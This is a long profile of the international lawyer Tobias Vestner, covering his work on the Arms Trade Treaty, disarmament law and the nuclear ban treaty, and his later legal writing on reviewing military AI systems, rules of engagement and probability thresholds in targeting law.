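# Tobias Vestner: career and work on the law of military AI

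## Legal training and work on the Arms Trade Treaty

Tobias Vestner is a Swiss and German international lawyer. He directs research and policy advice at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that trains diplomats, officials and military officers, and heads its security and law programme. His name appears on legal papers about how states should check military AI (any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics to autonomous weapons) before fielding it, and in commentary on the international summits on the subject. He is also an affiliate of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), where his profile page, *Tobias Vestner*, lists emerging technologies and the law of armed conflict as his current research focus.

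Vestner published his first paper on AI in 2021. In the decade before, much of his work was on the trade in conventional weapons, at first as a Swiss official who helped negotiate the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty (ATT).

### The law of armed conflict

Both subjects rest on international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict. It governs how the parties to a war may fight and whom they must spare, whichever side started it. Its main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols.

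Three rules form the core of the law of targeting. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the likely harm excessive.

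The rules on proportionality and precautions require a judgement before an attack, based on incomplete information. Officials who license arms exports face a similar problem even earlier, because the ATT requires them to assess whether a foreign army will break these rules with weapons it does not yet have.

### Education and first posts

Vestner's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a bachelor's degree in Swiss law from the University of Lausanne (2008), a master's in international and European law from the University of Geneva (2010) and a Master of Science in Foreign Service from Georgetown University in Washington (2016). He received a doctorate in international relations and political science from Geneva's Graduate Institute in 2024.

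Vestner first interned at Humanrights.ch, a Swiss human rights organisation, in the summer of 2008. In the winter of 2009 to 2010 he was a research intern for the University of Geneva's law clinic and the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, the UN-backed court that tried suspects in the 2005 assassination of former prime minister Rafik Hariri. In May 2010 he began a year as a legal trainee in the Law of Armed Conflict Section of the Swiss defence department. According to *Dr Tobias Vestner*, his staff page at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), he trained officers there in international humanitarian law and contributed to bilateral negotiations on military cooperation.

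From August 2011 to July 2014, Vestner was a policy adviser on export control at the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, the authority that licenses Swiss exports of war material. From April 2015 to May 2016, he was a fellow at Georgetown, where he wrote short pieces on multilateral institutions. He joined the GCSP in September 2016.

Vestner's export control job shaped his later writing on arms transfers. The Swiss arms trade was small, at about 730 million francs a year between 2008 and 2012, or 0.3 per cent of the country's goods exports. These figures come from the Swiss Federal Council's *Message concernant l'approbation du Traité sur le commerce des armes* (2014), in which the government asked parliament to approve the ATT. The War Material Act of 1996 required officials to refuse exports that would breach international law or Swiss foreign policy principles, but also to preserve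 enough arms industry for national defence. Vestner co-wrote an article on balancing these aims in 2012, and lists himself as principal author of a government report that year on export control law and practice across Europe.

### How states negotiated the treaty

The League of Nations tried to regulate the arms trade in the 1920s and failed. The campaign that produced the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) began in 1997 with a code of conduct that Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, drew up with other Nobel peace laureates. Britain backed a treaty in 2004. Two years later, seven states brought a resolution to the UN General Assembly, which set up a group of experts from 28 countries. The United States and Russia, the two largest exporters, were critical at first, but the US administration that took office after the 2008 election supported the treaty.

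Negotiators worked under a consensus rule, so any state could block the treaty. A four-week conference in New York in July 2012 ended without agreement after the United States, followed by Russia and China, asked for more time. A second conference met from 18 to 28 March 2013. On its last day Iran, North Korea and Syria objected, in part because the text did not ban deliveries to non-state actors. Supporters took the treaty to the General Assembly, where they needed only a majority, and it passed on 2 April 2013 with 156 votes in favour. The same three states voted against, and 22 abstained, including Russia, China and India.

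Switzerland wanted a strict treaty, as close as possible to its existing law, but told its negotiators to compromise if consensus was at stake. They sat on the drafting committee and held a vice-presidency at the 2012 conference. The Swiss Federal Council later wrote that the delegation had influenced the text, particularly on IHL, scope and technical questions of export control. This was the government's assessment of its own team, which drew on three departments and outside experts. The GCSP says Vestner took part in the UN negotiations, and he describes himself as a member of the Swiss delegation. Neither account links him to a particular clause.

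### What the treaty requires

The ATT covers eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms, but does not outlaw any weapon. It obliges each party to run a national control system for deciding on transfers, and two of its articles set the standard for those decisions.

Article 6 bans some transfers outright. A state may not authorise a transfer that would violate a UN Security Council arms embargo or the state's other treaty obligations, such as a ban on landmines. It also may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes as defined in treaties it has joined. How much a state must know is open to argument. A narrow reading requires actual knowledge that the crimes will happen, while a wider one also covers cases where the state should have known. The Swiss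 Federal Council came close to the wider reading, taking the view that weighty reasons to believe the arms would be used in such crimes are enough.

If Article 6 does not rule out an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. The state must also assess whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of IHL or human rights law, or an offence under treaties on terrorism or organised crime. It then considers measures that might reduce the risk. If an "overriding risk" of any of these harms remains, it must refuse the export.

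The treaty leaves "overriding" undefined. Vestner (2019), in *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, sets out three readings:

- Literally, the harms must outweigh the export's contribution to peace and security, so a large enough benefit can justify a serious risk.
- Switzerland declared on ratification that it asks whether the harm is more likely than not.
- New Zealand refuses whenever the risk is "substantial".

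### A hypothetical export

Suppose a manufacturer applies to sell sixty mortars to a government that has been fighting insurgents for two years. No embargo applies and no treaty bans mortars. UN investigators have reported that one of the army's brigades shelled villages, but the buyer says the mortars will go to a different brigade, which is stationed on the border and has a clean record. The licensing officials do not know that these mortars would be used to commit war crimes, so Article 6 probably does not prohibit the sale.

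For the next stage, Vestner proposes that officials work inwards from the region to the weapon. They would first assess whether a war between neighbouring states is likely, then the conflict inside the country and the government's past respect for IHL, then the receiving unit's mission, training and conduct, and finally the weapon itself. Mortars are fairly imprecise, and near a town they could easily cause the harm that the rules of distinction and proportionality exist to prevent. The army might also move them to the first brigade. The exporter could ask for a written undertaking against that, inspect after delivery and offer training in IHL, although Vestner notes a point from the treaty negotiations that training rarely has visible effects until long after a licence is issued.

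If the officials still put the chance of a serious violation at 40 per cent and see a real gain for border security, New Zealand's test would very likely block the sale. (The treaty itself uses no percentages.) The Swiss test would not block it, because the harm is less likely than not. Under the literal reading, the decision depends on how much weight officials give to border security. At 60 per cent, the Swiss test would also block the sale, but a state that balances harm against benefit could still approve it. States applying the same treaty text to the same facts can therefore reach opposite decisions.

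Switzerland would have refused whatever the ATT allowed, because in 2014 its War Material Ordinance ruled out exports to any country involved in an internal or international armed conflict.

### Swiss ratification

This is why the government could tell parliament that joining the treaty required no change to Swiss law. The Swiss Federal Council expected the gains to come from abroad, where states without export controls would have to introduce them and Swiss inspectors checking on delivered weapons would have a firmer legal basis. A small country also benefits from rules that bind states regardless of their power. The council expected almost no effect on the Swiss arms industry, since its mainly Western competitors already worked under stricter rules than the treaty's.

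In his own CV, Vestner names himself as principal author of a 40-page "Report for Ratification of the Arms Trade Treaty" from January 2014. The date and length fit the Federal Council's message of 29 January 2014, which the president of the Confederation and the federal chancellor signed on the government's behalf.

He had left the economic affairs secretariat by the time the Swiss ratification process finished. According to the official Swiss edition of the treaty, *Traité sur le commerce des armes* (2013), parliament approved it on 26 September 2014. Switzerland deposited its ratification on 30 January 2015, applied Articles 6 and 7 provisionally from that day, and became fully bound on 30 April.

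Swiss politics has since moved towards looser national rules on arms exports. In December 2025 parliament passed an amendment, the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026), which was open to a referendum challenge until April 2026. Under the amendment, the government may demand a promise not to re-export Swiss weapons if foreign policy, neutrality or security makes such a promise necessary. In 2014 these promises were a standard requirement. The government has also argued that it should be able to depart from its national export criteria, and named the ATT among the obligations that would still bind it. If it departs from those criteria, the treaty's threshold will matter more for Switzerland than it did in 2014.

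### Later writing on the treaty

At the GCSP, Vestner again studied what the treaty had changed. For *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, he read all 58 initial reports that parties had made public and examined the laws and policies of 20 states. He also used questionnaires and interviews with officials, to whom he promised anonymity. The Swiss foreign ministry helped fund the work.

Only nine of the 58 states reported that they had changed their rules, or planned to, after joining. They included Liberia, Paraguay and Sierra Leone, and none was a major exporter. European exporters had mostly concluded that they already complied. Vestner found their criteria on IHL and human rights broadly in line with Article 7, with some gaps. National laws tended to cover the risk that a weapon would be used to commit a violation but not the risk that it might facilitate one, for example when soldiers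 use rifles to round up people and then torture them. EU rules required members only to take terrorism and organised crime into account, whereas the ATT requires states to refuse an export if the risk is overriding. Many governments said they applied a fixed threshold, such as a "clear" risk, but their laws allowed them to consider benefits too, including the health of their own arms industry.

His main proposals were an information exchange among parties and closer links with human rights bodies, which could report what weapons they find at crime scenes and where those weapons came from. He also suggested that parties declare a duty under Article 6 to actively look for signs of planned atrocities. This duty would go further than the Swiss position of 2014, because a state could no longer avoid responsibility by not looking into the risk.

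Vestner acknowledges that the study covers only rules and procedures, and that the interviews did not reveal how officials weigh a real application. The treaty's working group on implementation invited him to present the findings in April 2019, according to GCSP's *Tobias Vestner Presents Study on Arms Trade Treaty Implementation* (2019).

A month later, Vestner published a more practical paper, *Synergies between the Arms Trade Treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2019). It compared the ATT with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an older group of 42 states, most of them exporters, that agree on detailed lists of goods to control and share information in confidence. He had attended meetings of both for Switzerland. The Wassenaar Arrangement has the technical expertise, while the ATT is legally binding and has far more members. He thought formal cooperation unrealistic, because Wassenaar members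 outside the treaty would block it and some importing countries regard Wassenaar as an illegitimate exporters' club. States that belong to both could still share ideas between the two informally, for instance by naming the same contact person for each.

By the end of 2020, Vestner was more worried about rivalry between the ATT and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States had renounced the ATT in April 2019, and China had joined in July 2020. *The New Geopolitics of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Vestner 2020) argued that China's entry strengthened the treaty, since its rules now covered the world's fifth-largest arms exporter, but also gave Beijing a say in what those rules mean. Much of the text is open to interpretation, and he warned that other states might follow a Chinese reading that gives less weight to human rights. Governments with poor human rights records could buy from China and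 point out that their supplier applies the same treaty as everyone else. Western exporters would then have to give up sales or lower their standards. He warned most strongly of a split in which China dominates the ATT, the United States leads Wassenaar, and each uses its institution against the other. He urged Washington to return and ratify, which he thought would require little change because American law already met the treaty's requirements.

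Bromund and Mosley (2023), in *How Progressives Enable China’s Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that China had joined the treaty to win applause and never meant to change its behaviour. Vestner had allowed for this possibility, writing that it was uncertain whether the treaty would restrain Chinese exports and that Beijing had announced no change in law or practice. He argued that membership gives China influence over the rules even if it exports as before.

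The United States did not take the course Vestner recommended. The Stimson Center's *Biden’s Missed Opportunity on the Arms Trade Treaty*, written for the treaty's tenth anniversary in December 2024, criticised the Biden administration for leaving the withdrawal in place throughout its term. By then the treaty had 116 member states, six more than when Vestner wrote. In August 2025 the parties agreed for the first time to draw up a five-year strategic plan, according to Wilton Park's *Advancing the ATT* (2026), a report on a conference held with the British foreign ministry. The Wassenaar Arrangement's recent trouble has come mainly from a different source, Russia's war in Ukraine. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that the war was still affecting the arrangement's work in 2025, though members managed small updates to the control lists.

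## Work at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy since 2016

Vestner joined the GCSP in September 2016 and wrote his later papers on the ATT there. The Swiss government set up the centre in 1995, building on a nine-month course for Swiss and foreign officials that Switzerland had started after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met near Geneva in 1985. Teaching is still central to its work. According to the GCSP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 1,960 people from more than 130 countries took part in 85 seminars and workshops in 2025. Its staff also publish research and host confidential talks between countries whose official contacts have broken down. In February 2025 they published options for a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine.

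### Who governs and funds the centre

The GCSP is a foundation whose council consists of 55 member states and the Canton of Geneva. The United States, China, India, Pakistan, Ukraine and Belarus have seats, and most members send their ambassador in Geneva. The council meets once a year and approves the accounts and the overall strategy. Its president is Jean-David Levitte, a former French ambassador to the UN, and its secretary is a senior official of the Swiss foreign ministry. The executive director, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Greminger, appoints the senior staff who run the centre.

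The centre spent 16.1 million francs in 2025. About a quarter of its annual funding comes from third parties. In recent years these have included seven council members that made voluntary contributions, among them the United States, China and Britain. They have also included the UN, the European Union, the Saudi foreign ministry and several private foundations. The centre does not itemise the other three quarters, but it names the Swiss Confederation as its supporter, so most of that money presumably comes from Switzerland.

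### Vestner's two posts

Vestner has headed the security and law programme since he arrived. His early papers there dealt with human shields, private military companies as targets, and a Swiss law on private security services abroad. GCSP listed eight publications on security and law in 2025, three of them by Vestner. The others included a study of how stereotypes affect negotiations on cyber rules, and a report by Chinese and European experts on when international law attributes a cyber operation to a state. He also teaches at the centre. The centre launched a self-paced course on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2025, but the annual report does not name its designer.

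In March 2022, Vestner also took charge of the research and policy advice department, which publishes five series of papers and runs monthly public debates. That August, he and Greminger edited a 55-page report, *The Russia-Ukraine War's Implications for Global Security*, which examined the war's consequences issue by issue.

GCSP says that Vestner regularly advises governments, international organisations and private firms, but does not name them. The department's projects give a better idea of the work:

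- The Swiss Armed Forces and Stanford University are its partners in a project on defence innovation. It has built a network of more than 80 experts, and it advises the Swiss military through workshops, desk research and an annual symposium for senior officers.
- With the Swiss foreign ministry and the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, it held an expert workshop on what the use of AI against terrorism means for human rights and the rule of law.
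- It ran workshops in Manila and Addis Ababa on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying that states comply. The aim was to help governments develop ideas for one.

Partners commission and pay for some of these projects, according to GCSP's *Research and Policy Advice* (2026). The centre reports the results as its own and does not identify Vestner's contribution. As of late 2026, its staff page still lists him in both posts.

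### Three books

Vestner wrote two of his books with Stuart Casey-Maslen, a law professor at the University of Pretoria and an associate fellow of the GCSP. They had already worked together on a 2013 briefing on the Arms Trade Treaty.

Their first book covers treaties that go further than the ATT. A disarmament treaty typically bans a type of weapon and obliges states to destroy their stocks. In *A Guide to International Disarmament Law*, Casey-Maslen and Vestner (2019) organise much of the subject by activity, with one chapter on using weapons or threatening to use them and another on development and testing, so readers can compare how treaties such as those on chemical weapons and landmines treat the same act. In a review for a Belgrade law journal, Stefanović (2020) recommended the book as a primer on a branch of law that academics had neglected. GCSP said the book should also help people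 apply the rules in practice (*Guide to International Disarmament Law Now Available*, 2019). Vestner co-created DisarmApp, an app on the subject, the following January.

In *International Law and Policy on the Protection of Civilians* (2022), Casey-Maslen and Vestner cover human rights law, the rules on when states may go to war, disarmament law and international criminal law, as well as the law of targeting. The second part deals with groups at particular risk, such as children and people with disabilities, and the third with the policies of states and of organisations such as the UN, the African Union and NATO.

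According to the introduction, people disagree even about the meaning of "civilian" and "protection". To a lawyer advising on an air strike, protection mainly means keeping civilian harm within legal limits, while for UN peacekeepers it can mean using force against a militia that threatens a village. Casey-Maslen (2022) points out in *Where is the United Nations Policy on the Protection of Civilians?* that the UN has no organisation-wide policy on the protection of civilians, although the Security Council and individual UN agencies treat it as a priority. The UN's peace operations department attributes the absence of a policy to the lack of a common definition.

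The third book, *Ethical Dilemmas in the Global Defense Industry* (2023), is a 536-page collection that Vestner edited with the American lawyer Daniel Schoeni. Its subject is close to his earlier work as a Swiss export official. Vestner co-wrote the introduction and wrote a chapter on what the industry contributes to national security.

### The nuclear ban treaty as a signal

Treaties bind only the states that join them, which is a problem for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). States negotiated the treaty in 2017, and it entered into force in 2021. It bans the use, possession and development of nuclear weapons, among other things, but the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, oppose it.

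Supporters hope the treaty will stigmatise nuclear weapons until even the governments that own them find them unacceptable. But a political declaration can also condemn a weapon, so the choice of a binding treaty needs further explanation. In *Treaty Law to Signal to Outsiders*, Vestner (2022) proposed that the treaty has a different function, which is to let its members send a message to the states outside it.

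He identifies four ways a treaty helps with this. It is public, so outsiders notice it. It separates members from outsiders, because a state has either joined or not. Its text spells out what the members mean. It also makes their message more credible, because they take on legal duties that would be awkward for a government that secretly wanted to keep a nuclear option.

The TPNW's members use it to tell outsiders that nuclear weapons are illegal, immoral and dangerous, and that disarmament should advance. Vestner thinks the message they communicate most effectively is that they want nothing to do with these weapons themselves. This message is about their own conduct, which the treaty directly governs. In this respect the TPNW resembles the treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones, and it could support a similar bargain. Nuclear powers could promise not to use nuclear weapons against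 its members (a negative security assurance) without joining the treaty or accepting its view of deterrence.

Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, had hinted at this signalling function when he criticised the treaty. He also commented on a draft of Vestner's article.

Vestner applied the idea before the article came out. In April 2022, when Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons, he and Juliette François-Blouin, a programme officer at the GCSP, suggested that Ukraine could join the TPNW. In *Can the TPNW Serve Ukraine?*, Vestner and François-Blouin (2022) acknowledged that Ukraine had already given up its Soviet weapons and promised in 1994 not to acquire others. They put more weight on the treaty's ban on stationing foreign nuclear weapons. Russia feared that Ukraine would come under NATO's nuclear protection, and the ban would commit Ukraine to staying out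 of it. They argued that this would make a Russian nuclear strike even harder to justify. Ukraine would also gain diplomatic allies among the treaty's members, who would have a legal duty to help the victims of a nuclear attack.

For the proposal to work, Russia had to believe that Ukraine's commitment would last, and to care about it. President Putin did not have to share the treaty's values, and the two authors thought his threats showed that he did not. The record was discouraging, because Ukraine had given up much more to signal its commitment in the 1990s, when it handed over its arsenal, and Russia invaded despite having promised in return to respect its borders.

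The argument also has a legal gap. The ban on stationing would keep American warheads off Ukrainian soil, but the United States can protect an ally with missiles based elsewhere. To rule out that protection too, Ukraine would have to rely on the treaty's broader ban on assisting or encouraging prohibited acts, and lawyers disagree about how much that ban covers.

Vestner and François-Blouin recognised that the plan would work only if the United States and other opponents of the treaty accepted it. Ukraine instead applied that September to join NATO, which relies on nuclear deterrence.

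### How states change the law

Vestner's doctoral thesis, on the same general subject, was titled *The Role and Use of International Law in International Security*. He presented it on 6 February 2024, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's announcement of the defence. Cédric Dupont supervised the thesis, and the committee also included Keith Krause and Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota. In keeping with his degree in political science, Vestner's work on treaties covers how states use the law as well as what it requires of them.

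A year later, in *Shaping the Evolution of International Law in View of its Core Effects*, Vestner (2025) set out a general scheme in which international law has three core effects: it constrains states, screens them (the sorting of insiders from outsiders in the nuclear article) and authorises what they do. The ATT can illustrate all three. It forbids some arms sales, distinguishes states that accept common rules from those that do not, and allows an exporter to defend a sale as lawful if the sale passed the required assessment.

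Because these effects are useful, states try to shape the law to their advantage. Vestner lists five methods: agreements and related initiatives, legal positions, state activity, court cases and scholarship. For example, China could try to shift the meaning of the ATT without amending the treaty, by publishing a narrow reading of the "overriding risk" test, exporting arms in line with that reading, and encouraging academics to defend it. Vestner concludes that researchers who study negotiation pay too much attention to treaty-making and too little to the other methods.

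### Outside posts and independence

Vestner appears to have given up his fellowships at NATO, the University of Exeter and the UN's disarmament research institute, and taken on positions at Stanford and Sciences Po, since he issued a CV in early 2024. The CV lists the three fellowships as current and does not mention Stanford or Sciences Po. Profiles from Stanford's CISAC and the GCSP put the fellowships in the past, but a lecturer profile at the Geneva Graduate Institute still presents them as current.

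| Institution | Role | Start | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Armed Forces Staff | Reserve legal adviser | October 2016 | Current |
| Processes of International Negotiation (PIN), a research programme at the GCSP | Member of the steering committee; chair, according to CISAC | May 2023 | Current |
| CISAC, Stanford University | Visiting scholar, then affiliate | After early 2024 | Current (affiliate) |
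| Paris School of International Affairs, Sciences Po | Visiting professor | After early 2024 | Current |
| SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe | Fellow in the legal office | July 2019 | Past |
| University of Exeter | Honorary senior research fellow | January 2020 | Past |
| UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) | Non-resident fellow | September 2020 | Past |

He has also sat on the board of the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War since 2018.

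These posts give Vestner access to military lawyers and diplomats, but they also tie him to the institutions he writes about. His closest ties are to the Swiss state. It supports his employer and is a partner in some of his department's projects, and he serves its armed forces as a reserve legal adviser. These ties are relevant to his writing on how armed forces ought to behave. Outside funding can also affect which subjects the department studies, since partners may commission the work they pay for.

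GCSP states that its experts' views are their own and do not necessarily reflect those of the centre or its partners, so Vestner's papers are not statements of GCSP or Swiss policy. The disclaimer does not rule out that a funder influenced a particular paper, but there is no public evidence that one did, and some of his positions would have been unwelcome to the institutions around him. While a fellow at NATO's headquarters, he suggested that Ukraine join a treaty that the alliance's leading member opposes. In 2020 he warned that China, whose government sits on GCSP's council and has given the centre money, might weaken the human rights standards of the ATT.

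## Legal writing on military AI since 2021

Vestner's first paper on AI came out in February 2021. By the end of July he had also published a working paper on military operations and an article on AI and Swiss security for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a Zurich newspaper. In late 2020 he was still publishing on disarmament treaties, weapons in outer space and the ATT. The date of his turn to AI is inferred from the publication list in his CV, which has no earlier title on the subject. He must have begun the research somewhat earlier, because the first paper is a 46-page article in a peer-reviewed journal. His profiles at GCSP and CISAC do not explain why he took up AI.

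Like the export officials in Vestner's earlier work, lawyers who review military AI systems have to make a judgement in advance, in their case about how a system will behave in battle. Much of his writing on AI concerns this early stage, when armed forces can still build legal limits into a system or into the orders for its use.

### Reviewing systems that apply the law themselves

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews, according to Russell Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026). The United States and Israel review new weapons although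 neither has joined the protocol.

For an ordinary weapon, such as a new artillery shell, reviewers mainly ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. They leave the proportionality of a particular attack to the commander, who will know the target and its surroundings.

In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021), Vestner and Altea Rossi argued that legal reviewers must check more when an AI system is involved in targeting. (Vestner's CV names Rossi as co-author, but GCSP's web page for the article names someone else.) For example, if an army buys a drone that classifies vehicles as military or civilian without human input, software finished months earlier applies the rule of distinction, and no commander looks at each vehicle. The reviewers therefore have to check in advance whether the software tells military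 vehicles from civilian ones well enough.

To assess whether a drone that uses AI is lawful, lawyers need to know how it will behave, and AI systems are hard to predict. Engineers handle this problem through verification and validation, testing whether a system meets its specification and does its job in realistic conditions. They normally finish before the lawyers start. But the drone's specification has to express the legal rule in technical terms, for instance as a level of confidence below which the drone must not fire. When engineers test whether the drone respects that limit, they are also testing whether it obeys the law. Vestner and Rossi concluded that the technical and legal assessments ultimately become one.

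The two assessments can still produce different results. If the specification treated every pick-up truck in a district as military, the drone could pass all its tests and still attack civilians. Someone with legal training has to judge the specification itself, preferably before the engineers start building.

Buchan, a law professor at the University of Reading, reads Article 36 as requiring a legal review, not a technical one, although reviewers must understand the technology well enough to assess the engineers' evidence. He gives several reasons why good test results may mislead them. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network succeeds, so its record may owe more to luck than to design. Its training data may be incomplete or biased, and a system that keeps learning may start to behave in new ways. An enemy can also deceive the system, for example by altering a school bus so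 that the system classifies it as a military transport. If the engineers cannot satisfy the reviewers on these points, the reviewers may have to restrict or prohibit the system.

Buchan also leaves more of the targeting rules to commanders. He imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that can tell combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers would give commanders a checklist for deploying it only in suitable conditions. This works if the commander can foresee what the vehicle will encounter. If it encounters a crowd an hour after setting out, only its software can apply the law in time, and Vestner and Rossi's demand for a fuller review is then more convincing. Their position has further support from the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence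 Capabilities*, which notes that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions may become relevant to reviews of military AI.

Many military AI systems do not fire weapons. Israel's Lavender system, for example, marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets, and officers then decide whom to attack. Buchan would still require a review of Lavender because it feeds directly into targeting, but not of software that only helps a ship navigate.

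### When to repeat a review

In December 2025 Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, a former GCSP colleague, published *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, a post for West Point's Lieber Institute. They looked for practical answers in cyber operations, where tools raise a similar problem to AI systems because operators often modify them for a particular target. They borrowed a standard from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert manual on how international law applies to cyber operations. It requires a new review after "significant changes" to a tool, but not after minor ones that leave its operational effects the same. They admitted that the boundary is hard to draw.

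Buchan uses the same test. He thinks an army needs a new review if it modifies software that defends its own network so that the software can pursue attackers into theirs, but not if it makes a drone lighter to save fuel. He rejects the idea that states must review AI systems continuously, whereas Australia plans to extend reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their service. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a research paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, also favours repeated assessment, as a core part of operational planning. Vestner and Borgesano accept the test but think that repeated reviews may be necessary even during active fighting.

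The threshold is easiest to apply when someone decides to change a system. A system that learns in the field may change significantly without anyone noticing, so an army would have to test it regularly to find out whether a new review is due. In practice, such testing comes close to the continuous review that Buchan rejects.

Vestner and Borgesano disagree more clearly with Buchan over who should do the reviewing. They suggest that Germany's approach to cyber tools, which combines legal reviews with operational planning, could be useful for AI. Military lawyers who advise commanders can then do some of the reviewing. Buchan doubts that commanders and their lawyers will have the technical knowledge to review a complex AI system, or access to experts who do. Planning staff could perhaps check a modest update against an earlier full review, but their check could hardly replace that review.

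### What rules of engagement can fix

The people who use the system need to know the conditions that reviewers set. Buchan proposes including them in rules of engagement (ROE), the orders that specify when, where and how the military may use force or particular capabilities. Vestner had been working on ROE for AI since 2021.

In *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, Vestner (2021) examined five instruments that armed forces use to prepare and run operations. He asked how AI might affect each instrument and how the instrument might be used to control AI.

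| Instrument | Likely use of AI | What it can settle about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Monitoring the battlefield, simulating conflicts, predicting other states' reactions | Why the armed forces want AI and what they want it for |
| Doctrine | Little, since doctrine expresses an organisation's beliefs and identity | Which tasks people must keep, and whether AI counts as a tool or an agent |
| Plans | Drafting and testing many courses of action; Vestner expected the largest effect here in the short to medium term | How an operation will use AI systems |
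| ROE | Helping staff to coordinate and update the rules | Limits on a system and its operators in a specific mission |
| Orders | Recommendations to soldiers, but probably no formal orders | Little, since programming and operator input take the place of orders |

Vestner saw a risk that AI systems would in effect give the orders, whatever the formal chain of command, if their recommendations arrived too fast or were too complex for soldiers to question.

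He developed the part on ROE in an August 2024 post for the Lieber Institute, *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that rules for military AI must be holistic, specific, and concrete yet flexible, and that ROE already have these qualities. They combine political, military and legal considerations, so they can also include ethical limits. Staff can write separate rules for each use, since an autonomous weapon needs different limits from software that manages health care. ROE also give concrete instructions for a mission and state which commanders may change them as events develop.

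Suppose an army sends surveillance drones with AI target recognition to a border area. Its rules of engagement (ROE) could confine the drones to a strip ten kilometres wide and allow them to search for and track vehicles, but not people. An operator would have to approve every strike and consult a legal adviser before any strike near a village. The authority to strike would lapse after two hours unless a superior renewed it. The drones would have to flag anything unexpected, such as a vehicle with medical markings, and only the brigade commander could widen the zone. The figures are invented, but Vestner's post covers each type of limit. He adds that ROE can specify when an algorithm has developed new features that call for another legal review, which would make the "significant changes" test part of daily operations.

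Rules of engagement cannot make an unreliable system reliable. If the drones often mistake tractors for armoured vehicles, requiring an operator to approve each strike helps only if the operator has the time and information to notice the mistake. Vestner's 2021 paper notes that people may rely too much on a system's output. It also warns that AI could produce more finely graded rules that change more quickly, making it harder for staff to keep track of who may use force and when.

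The flexibility that Vestner values in ROE is also a drawback, because a commander with the right authority can relax a limit during a mission, perhaps under pressure from events, as long as the change stays within the law. ROE are one force's instructions to its own members, so they do not bind other states. Vestner presents them as a way to carry out international rules and national policies, and they cannot replace either.

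### Turning targeting law into numbers

A rule that an operator must approve each strike leaves the legal judgement to a person, but if the system makes part of that judgement, someone has to decide what the law means in terms that software can use. Vestner discussed the consequences in a March 2024 working paper, *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*. The final version, *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization*, appeared in an Edward Elgar collection dated 2026.

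Vestner asks how AI will change the law, a question lawyers ask less often than how the law applies to AI. He credits the Swiss law professor Marco Sassòli with suggesting earlier that AI might make international humanitarian law clearer, and tries to show which terms would change and how. He starts from the vagueness of the law of targeting, which relies on what a reasonable commander would decide in good faith with the information available. Because software needs precise parameters, he argues, armed forces that use it for targeting will have to turn qualitative terms into quantities, and statistical certainty will then tend to replace the reasonable commander as the standard. Vestner calls the growing reliance on data and algorithms "mechanisation", and the resulting shift towards fixed, measurable criteria "objectivisation".

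His simplest example is the rule on doubt in Additional Protocol I. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that a person is a civilian and that a normally civilian building, such as a school or house, is not in military use. The Protocol does not specify how much uncertainty amounts to doubt. Vestner suggests that an army could set a threshold, such as 80 per cent certainty that an object contributes effectively to military action.

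Suppose a system gives each of 100 buildings an 80 per cent probability of being a military objective. If its probabilities are accurate, about 80 are military objectives and 20 are civilian. An army that applies an 80 per cent threshold may treat all 100 as free of doubt, and attacking them all would hit about 20 civilian buildings by mistake. Attacking buildings with higher scores would produce fewer mistakes, about five in 100 at 95 per cent. The rule of proportionality separately covers any civilians the army expects to harm in attacking the real targets.

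All this assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate. If it was trained on data from one city and the army uses it in another, only 60 of those 100 buildings might be military, even though the screen still shows 80 per cent.

Vestner argues that the threshold can never be below 50 per cent, because there would then be more uncertainty than certainty, which amounts to doubt. If an army struck 100 buildings that were each 40 per cent likely to be military objectives, about 60 would be civilian. Switzerland uses the same "more likely than not" test for "overriding risk" in the Arms Trade Treaty. But at 51 per cent, an army would still hit about 49 civilian buildings out of 100, and few people would say that a commander facing those odds had no doubt. The 50 per cent floor therefore excludes lower thresholds without showing that any higher one is lawful. Vestner does not propose it as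 the standard, and he expects thresholds to vary with the situation, the target and the likely civilian harm.

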